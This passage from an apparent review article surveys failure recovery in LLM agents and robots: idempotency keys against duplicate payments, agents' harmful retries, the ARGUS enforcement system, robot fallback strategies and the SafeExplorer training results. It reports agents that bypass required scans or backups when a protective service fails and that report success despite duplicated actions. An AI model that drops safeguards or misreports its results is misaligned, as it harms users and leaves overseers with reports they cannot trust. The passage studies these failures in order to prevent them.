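Checking the record does not prevent a duplicate if the original request is still on its way. The agent finds no charge and sends the request again, and then the service carries out both. In this situation, even the strongest models repeated the action in 56% of runs. More careful checking alone could not have prevented this, because a lost request and a delayed one look the same until the delayed one arrives. Never retrying leaves a lost payment unpaid, but retrying may make a delayed payment go through twice. Li proves that checking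 and waiting cannot rule out both errors unless the agent knows the longest possible delay.

A better solution is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the agent attaches to its request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the agent can safely resend the request with the same key. When every service in LIMBO accepted such keys, the overall share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had left out the key or changed it between attempts. In 90% of runs with a repeated action, the agent reported that it completed the task, so its report is a poor way to detect the error.

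*UndoBench* (2026) supports putting this protection in the service. When all its simulated services filtered out repeats, none of 960 runs produced a duplicate, although some still failed because of planning errors. But an agent can avoid duplicates and still not know what happened. In a test from *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a system without reconciliation still suppressed repeated actions after a crash but could not determine whether the original action had succeeded.

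These studies created the faults deliberately. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined failures that arose naturally when agents wrote their own code. A block of code might add an item to a shopping cart, create an address and then crash while placing the order. The first two changes remain, but the agent often rewrites the whole block and runs it again. In 30 of 143 such cases, the recovery caused harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate a rate of about 25%. Nearly all of the 143 cases involved a shopping application, and most of the runs came from older or smaller models, so current agents may do better.

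Two thirds of these harmful recoveries repeated an earlier action. The others deleted the user's data or did something wrong for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product. An idempotency key cannot stop a wrong action that the agent has not taken before. In an experiment with 17 cases, keys did not noticeably reduce duplicates, because the model gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote the code.

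### Why going back is often not enough

Rollback can also fail when no outside service is involved, because the agent may repeat the decision that caused the failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run, and the agents then built on it. Restoring their earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the error lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would have followed the same faulty plan again.

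In 68 of the runs, the agents had evidence of the error before the final failure, but they acted on it in only 7. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it. For instance, an agent that has mistaken the wrong web page for the right one can try many different searches without finding the answer.

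The study cannot show how often agents recover, because it includes only failed runs. A language model did the annotation, and the researchers have not yet checked its agreement with human annotators on the full set of questions. None of the runs caused lasting effects in outside systems, so the study provides no direct evidence about duplicate payments.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of real recovery with a calculation. They assume that a correct agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and that an agent with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly. An agent that never corrects its errors then has about an 11% chance of getting through 100 steps without irreversible failure. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, this rises to about 64%. The per-step percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why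 recovery can matter a great deal on long tasks even when errors are rare.

### Keeping the safety requirements in the new plan

A recovering agent may also reach its goal by dropping a safeguard. Suppose it has to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it, and the scanner stops working. The failure itself does no harm, but the agent causes harm when it recovers by switching to a tool that uploads the report without a scan.

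Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested seven language models on tasks that required a scan, a backup or an access check. When the protective service temporarily failed, agents dropped the protection in 41 of 249 runs. When failures occurred at random points, they did so in 9 of 247. The agent still completed its task in 39 of these 50 runs, which would have passed as successes in a test of the result alone. Agents also skipped the protection in 84 of 251 runs in which every tool worked, so recovery was not the only cause. Clear warnings did not reliably prevent unprotected actions. In a further experiment, agents continued with one in 68 runs even after a genuine check had shown that the protection was missing.

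The researchers' system, ARGUS, attaches each requirement to the effect it is meant to control instead of to a step in the original plan. The rule "no file may leave without a valid scan of its current contents" then applies whichever tool sends the file. If the scanner fails, the requirement still applies. The agent can use another scanner, but merely attempting a scan is not enough, and if the file changes after a scan, the agent must have it scanned again.

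The agent can submit a replacement plan, which ARGUS first tries out on copies of the files. This reveals errors in the order of steps. For example, if a plan edits a file before copying it, the backup contains the edited version instead of the original. ARGUS checks the requirements again immediately before each real action, because the file or the agent's permissions may have changed since the trial.

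Ma and colleagues compared three set-ups in 864 runs: no enforcement, blocking alone, and blocking with advice on how to meet the missing requirement. All 97 observed losses of protection occurred without enforcement, as we should expect if every sensitive action has to pass a correct check. The differences in task completion are more interesting. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with advice. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Other models gained little, one of them because it already completed nearly every task with blocking alone.

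The agents had the same recovery tools in all three set-ups, so the difference came from telling them what was missing and how to provide it. They rarely submitted a whole plan for checking, and ARGUS accepted only 23 such plans in the entire experiment.

A separate test used scripted actions to examine what happens when permission changes between planning and acting. A version of ARGUS that relied on the earlier permission let through all 112 actions for which that permission was out of date. A version that checked the current permission just before each action blocked all 112 and still allowed legitimate recoveries. Neither version can protect against a tool that bypasses the check.

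## When a recovery mechanism helps and when it makes matters worse

When a safety layer rejects an action, it has to substitute another, and the simplest is to stop. Some designs do this, while others try to move the agent back to safety. Researchers disagree about whether a recovery controller that sometimes fails is better than none. Experiments from 2026 suggest that stopping can ruin task performance without making the agent any safer than backing away would, and that an unreliable recovery controller can cause more accidents than it prevents.

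### Stopping compared with backing away

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested four fallbacks on a simulated robot arm that carries groceries past a battery. A metal object can short-circuit the battery by bridging both terminals, but not by touching only one. The researchers counted a run as hazardous if the load came within 20 millimetres of both terminals at once.

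A trained model controlled the arm from camera images and a written instruction. At each step, the filter predicted the load's position over the next three steps and rejected the action if the load would come too close. It then used one of these fallbacks:

- *Holding* cancels the movement.
- *Retreat* moves the load in the permitted direction that increases its clearance most.
- *Sampled search* goes through a list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the proposed action, and takes the first that passes the test.
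- *Barrier projection* looks for the smallest change that keeps at least half of the current safety margin, and holds if it finds none.

The table gives results for two safety tests, in per cent, with 192 runs per row. One test rejects an action if the load would come within 20 millimetres of both terminals, and the other rejects an action if the load would come within 10 millimetres of either.

| | Both-terminal test: success | Both-terminal test: hazard | Either-terminal test: success | Either-terminal test: hazard |
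|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8 | 26.9 | 44.8 | 26.9 |
| Holding | 14.6 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 4.7 |
| Retreat | 42.7 | 1.6 | 44.3 | 1.6 |
| Barrier projection | 46.9 | 14.1 | 45.3 | 15.6 |
| Sampled search | 50.0 | 21.9 | 51.6 | 35.9 |

Holding cut task success by two thirds and was no safer than retreat. With the both-terminal test, the filter intervened on 20.6% of steps with holding and 2.0% with retreat, probably because the camera image hardly changes when the arm stands still, so the model keeps outputting the same forbidden movement.

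The other two fallbacks follow the common principle of changing the proposed action as little as possible. They left far more hazard than retreat did, and neither improved task success by a statistically significant amount. Cao and colleagues think this is because a small correction keeps the load near the boundary, where the next movement can easily take it across. The either-terminal test also passes a load that is 15 millimetres from both terminals, even though that still counts as hazardous, so a fallback that stays just outside the filter's boundary can leave the load in danger.

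This doesn't show that barrier methods are unsafe in general, because the projection was approximate and had no formal guarantee. The researchers also kept the margin fixed when they compared fallbacks, so projection might have done as well as retreat with a larger margin.

Retreat still outperformed holding when the battery's position changed from run to run, with a success rate of 70.3% compared with 54.2% and a hazard rate of 0.5% compared with 2.1%. Sampled search did better here than in the main test, with 74.5% success and a hazard rate of 2.6%.

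Retreat also depends on accurate measurements. When the filter's value for the size of the load was off by about 10 millimetres, the hazard rate under the either-terminal test rose from 1.6% to 12.0%. Errors of about 20 millimetres in the terminals' positions raised it only to 9.4%. Position errors can partly cancel out, but a load that is bigger than the filter's value is closer to both terminals than the filter calculates.

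### A ladder of fallbacks

A robot can also combine several responses. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a system that generates a set of possible actions and removes those that fail a fixed safety check. If none is left, the robot works through a four-step ladder:

1. It *stops*, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
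2. It *reverses*, replaying its recent movements backwards to the last state in which at least one action passed the check.
3. It *replans*, generating more varied actions over a shorter horizon.
4. It *calls a human* to steer it remotely.

The robot is supposed to try each step on the list until one succeeds, but Zhong and colleagues do not define success. If stopping were enough, the robot would rarely get past the first step. A working system therefore needs a rule for when a stopped robot should try something else.

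Like a predictive filter, the safety check ensures the robot can still brake after each action if its model is correct. An unexpectedly heavy load can lengthen the braking distance, a depth sensor can miss a transparent obstacle, and a person can step into the robot's path after the check.

Even a successful stop can be unsafe. Another vehicle or person may be moving towards the robot, or the robot may need to keep moving to stay upright. Standing still is also wrong if the robot is already in violation and the harm grows with time. For example, holding a metal load across two battery terminals prolongs the short circuit.

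Zhong and colleagues tested the system in simulated household tasks, with 600 runs per version. The table gives the results in per cent.

| | Task success | Collision | Stuck | Human intervention | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 54 | 18 | 12 | 21 | 0 |
| With a one-step collision check | 53 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 6 |
| With the full safety check | 55 | 4 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| With the full check and a learned ranking of actions | 62 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 8 |

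The full safety check greatly reduced collisions, but the robot got stuck more often. Ranking the permitted actions by predicted progress and risk lowered the stuck rate to 9%, so part of the solution was to choose better actions before the robot needed a fallback.

The results do not show whether reversing or replanning adds anything to stopping. Zhong and colleagues call how often each step is used a key measure, but report only the total. They report 70% "recovery success" for the complete system, but a version with no safety check, which never used the ladder, scored 48%, so the measure must include more than the ladder's own recoveries.

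### Learning while another controller sometimes takes over

A walking robot that is losing its balance often cannot simply stop. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) train a walking policy alongside a recovery controller that steadies the robot instead of stopping it, aiming to reduce the number of falls during training.

The trigger is the robot's distance from a normal upright pose, calculated from its height and tilt. While this distance is at most d, the task policy acts. Beyond d, the recovery controller takes over until the robot is back within d or has fallen. The limit d starts very small and grows during training, so the task policy gradually gets more freedom. This is early recovery, because exceeding d is only a warning and the violation itself is a fall, which ends the episode.

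The researchers trained the recovery controller to stand up and stay stable from random poses, then kept it fixed while the task policy learned.

The takeovers create a problem for the learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, but it assumes that the task policy it is training chose the action, which is false whenever the recovery controller acts. A common correction, *importance sampling*, weights each action by how likely the task policy was to choose it, divided by how likely the other controller was. But this recovery controller always picks one exact action from a continuous range, so it has no probability density to divide by.

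SafeExplorer leaves the recovery steps out of the policy update and uses a *masked gradient*:

∇J = E[ R · Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ], where the sum covers only the steps on which the task policy acted.

Here π is the task policy, J is the expected return with both controllers in place, and R is the return of the whole run. The probability of a run depends on the task policy's choices, the recovery controller's choices and the environment's responses. Adjusting the task policy changes only the probabilities of its own choices, so the other terms drop out of the gradient.

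Suppose the task policy acts for 10 steps, then the recovery controller acts for 20, and the robot falls. The update counts the fall against the task policy's 10 actions, but it does not count the 20 recovery actions against the policy.

Recovery steps earn no reward during training. If a recovery succeeds after k steps, the state in which it began therefore has the value

V(start) = γᵏ · V(end).

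With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a 5-step recovery preserves 95% of the later value, while a 159-step recovery preserves only 20%. This creates an incentive for the task policy to avoid situations that take a long time to recover from.

The task policy never acts beyond d, so the masked gradient does not train it to act there. SafeExplorer therefore also trains the policy to imitate the recovery controller, but only on recoveries that succeeded, giving no weight to actions from those that ended in a fall.

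### Results on three simulated robots

Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane; Ant, which has four legs; and a model of Unitree's four-legged Go1. They trained each method ten times per robot, for 8 million steps on HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million on Go1.

The researchers compared SafeExplorer with ordinary PPO and with two constrained methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which train a single policy to stay below 0.05 falls per episode. They also adapted two earlier recovery schemes to PPO, one from *Recovery RL* and the other from *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), which also penalises the policy for needing recovery. Both adaptations used SafeExplorer's trigger and recovery controller, and differed from SafeExplorer only in how they learned from recovery steps.

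The table gives average falls over the whole of training.

| | HalfCheetah falls | Ant falls | Go1 falls | Ant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Adapted Recovery RL | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| Adapted legged-robot method | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 | 70 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

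SafeExplorer had about 255 times fewer falls than PPO on HalfCheetah, 43 times fewer on Ant and 21 times fewer on Go1. It also earned the highest reward on Ant and Go1, where it reached 5,509. On HalfCheetah it earned 3,855, about as much as PPO.

The constrained methods were just as safe on HalfCheetah but earned lower rewards (2,768 for CPO and 2,743 for PPO-Lagrangian). They were the better choice for a modest reward target, typically reaching 2,400 after about one fall, compared with eight for SafeExplorer. On Ant, CPO had about as many falls as SafeExplorer but earned less than half the reward. On Go1, CPO fell more often than PPO and ended training with 0.96 falls per episode, about 19 times its limit.

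### How an agent keeps returning to danger

The recovery controller was unreliable on Ant. Daneshmand and colleagues recorded the states in which it took over during training and replayed the recoveries. The recoveries succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on HalfCheetah and Go1, but only 70% to 91% of the time on Ant, depending on how the task policy was trained.

A failure rate of this size matters because the robot has to recover repeatedly. The task policy leaves the region within d, and the recovery controller either fails or brings the robot back. If the task policy has learned nothing from the episode, it soon leaves again. The chance of at least one fall in ten recovery attempts is about 60% with a 91% success rate and 97% with a 70% success rate.

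This cycle probably explains why both adapted recovery schemes led to more falls on Ant than PPO without any recovery. Tightening the trigger reduced the adapted version of Recovery RL's falls to 15,628, fewer than PPO's, but its reward was only 103.

These results do not show how the original methods would perform on Ant. The adaptation left out Recovery RL's risk estimate and original learning algorithm. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that Recovery RL's relabelling of recovery steps biases PPO. But when the trigger depends only on the state, the rejected action has no effect on what happens next, so relabelling should mostly add noise rather than bias.

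The following table gives reward and falls for versions of SafeExplorer with some parts removed, again averaged over ten runs. "Calculated values" refers to the γᵏ formula.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery steps included in the policy update | 4,884 / 165 | 1,364 / 4,505 | 6,004 / 2,844 |
| Masked gradient and calculated values, no imitation | 2,608 / 243 | 460 / 30,321 | 4,641 / 1,436 |
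| Masked gradient and imitation, no calculated values | 4,278 / 72 | 2,866 / 662 | 5,049 / 626 |
| Full method | 3,855 / 15 | 2,698 / 866 | 5,509 / 830 |

On Ant, imitation made by far the largest difference. The masked gradient has the stronger theoretical justification, but without imitation it did worse than the version that simply included the recovery steps. Imitation also changed which states the robot had to recover from. In one run of each version, the same recovery controller succeeded 91% of the time when the task policy had learned by imitation and 70% when it had not, and the policy trained with imitation needed recovery less than half as often. A recovery controller's success rate therefore depends partly on the task policy.

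The table shows the value of imitation more clearly than the value of ignoring failures, because it doesn't include a version that imitates every recovery. A variant that weighted each recovery by its estimated benefit had 11,745 falls on Ant over five runs, which suggests that how failures are treated matters.

### A weak controller can be worse than none

Daneshmand and colleagues tested the effect of reliability more directly on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker that falls quickly once it loses its balance. They measured each recovery controller's *catch rate* from 200 states close to a fall. Without help, the walker fell within about 20 steps in 88% to 97% of such states. They then trained the walker with each controller, keeping the trigger and everything else the same.

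| Recovery controller | Falls during training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37,954 | 848 |
| 58% catch rate | 115,608 | 30 |
| 72% catch rate | 120,080 | 29 |
| 97% catch rate | 9,634 | 636 |

The best controller cut falls by about three quarters. The other two roughly tripled them, even though each could save the robot from most of the states in the catch-rate test. The robot learned almost nothing with these two, so it kept getting into situations that the controller often could not handle.

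The controller must start to help at some catch rate between 72% and 97%, but three controllers are too few to locate that point, and it will also vary between robots. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring the catch rate before training, since in this test it predicted the outcome better than the reward the controller had earned in its own training.

Recovery also depends on whether the controller takes over when it is needed. With an earlier distance formula as the trigger, even the 97% controller reduced falls only slightly, to between 33,003 and 35,477. In runs with that formula, 61% of falls happened in episodes where the recovery controller never took over. The new formula measured height and tilt relative to the thresholds at which the robot counts as having fallen.

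A fallback policy that earns little reward can still be very useful, but one that often fails to prevent accidents can do harm. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start from a cautious policy that performs poorly at the task. The agent explores optimistically but falls back on this policy when a pessimistic prediction calls for it. The researchers prove that the agent stays safe throughout learning and eventually reaches an optimal policy.

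### Dependence on the recovery controller

If a policy rarely falls during training, it may have learned to stay safe, or the recovery controller may just keep rescuing it. Switching the controller off shows which explanation is right. The table compares SafeExplorer's reward near the end of training with and without the controller.

| | Reward with recovery | Reward without recovery | Steps under recovery |
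|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0% |
| Ant | 2,906 | 2,912 | 0% |
| Go1 | 5,384 | 4,800 | 4.8% |
| Walker2D (97% controller) | 636 | 260 | 27.3% |

The HalfCheetah and Ant policies no longer needed recovery. Without it, they fell 0 and 0.12 times per episode, respectively. The Go1 policy lost 11% of its reward and fell 0.39 times per episode. The Walker2D policy lost more than half its reward and did much worse than a policy trained without recovery, which earned a reward of 861.

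In a separate test on Ant with recovery switched off, SafeExplorer's policy scored 3,124, compared with 299 for PPO and 83 and 70 for the two adapted recovery schemes. Agents trained with those two schemes had therefore not learned to perform well without recovery.

A robot's dependence on its recovery controller is acceptable if the controller stays in place after training, as Daneshmand and colleagues intend. But the robot is then only as reliable as the controller and the trigger that activates it.

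How often the task policy gets control affects what it can learn. When the researchers kept Ant's trigger tight throughout training, the robot fell 4 times but earned a reward of only 990, about what it gets for standing upright. With a loose trigger throughout, it fell 25,700 times and earned 469. SafeExplorer avoids both outcomes by loosening the trigger on a fixed schedule.

Other methods decide case by case when to return control to the task policy. Shithil and Liu, for example, use limits on risk and uncertainty that they set from recorded data. *UniIntervene++* (2026) criticises its closest predecessor, UniIntervene, for not adapting the return of control as the task policy improves. Returning control too early puts a weak policy back in danger, but waiting too long leaves an improved policy with less practice.

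### Counting the falls that trained the rescuer

SafeExplorer's recovery controllers also fell while they were learning. If a method without recovery has P falls, SafeExplorer has F, the recovery controller had C, and n training runs share that controller, the overall reduction is

P / (F + C/n).

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls while training the recovery controller (C) | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
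| Reduction compared with PPO, one run | 21.3 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction compared with PPO, 40 runs | 200 times | 29 times | 18 times |

The headline figures of 255, 43 and 21 greatly overstate the benefit for a single run. On Ant, SafeExplorer's total is 18,589 falls, compared with 838 for CPO and 3,586 for PPO-Lagrangian, neither of which needs a recovery controller. SafeExplorer earns more reward than either, but it would have fewer falls per run than PPO-Lagrangian only if at least seven runs shared the controller.

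A team can train the recovery controller in simulation or on a protected test rig, where falls do little damage, and then use it on an expensive robot. SafeExplorer's experiments were all in simulation, so they do not show whether the controller would still work on a real robot. Task training was also long, at 8 million steps on HalfCheetah and Ant, which would correspond to about 111 hours of robot time.

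### What a fair test must report

None of the experiments with the battery, the fallback ladder or SafeExplorer deliberately starts after a violation. They measure how well agents avoid hazards, collisions or falls, and therefore test early recovery. A test of re-entry can use the function h, which is negative outside the safe set. It starts the agent at h < 0 and follows it for a fixed time, including a period after its first return. It should report at least the following:

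- *Start states.* The results should say how the researchers chose the violating states and how severe the violations were. They should include states that the task policy actually reaches, since random poses may be easier or harder. A comparison without the recovery mechanism shows how many agents would have returned anyway, as the catch-rate test did for falls.
- *Re-entry rate and time.* The rate is the share of runs in which h reaches zero or more within the time limit. An average time that leaves out the failures is misleading. If one agent returns in 2 seconds in half of its runs and never in the rest, it should not rank above one that always returns in 3 seconds.
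- *Depth of violation.* This is the largest value of −h before the agent returns. Two agents can take equally long, while one first moves much further into danger. The total violation over time is also useful if harm accumulates.
- *Relapse.* The test should count how often h becomes negative again after the first return, and say how long it kept watching. Without this count, the controller with the wrong model in Dorsey and colleagues' test would look like a success.
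- *Task performance and dependence.* A robot that stops forever may avoid collisions, so the results need to include task success, how often each fallback acts, and how often a human has to help. A further test with recovery switched off shows what the task policy has learned.
- *Training cost.* The count should include violations and robot time spent on training the recovery controller, and the number of later runs that share it.

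SafeExplorer's data include some of these measures for a milder kind of violation. If the rule had been to stay within d of the upright pose, each takeover would have begun with a violation, and each successful recovery would have been a re-entry into the allowed region. Recoveries lasted an average of about 0.25 seconds on HalfCheetah, 8 seconds on Ant and 0.2 seconds on Go1, and one in eleven on Ant ended in a fall.
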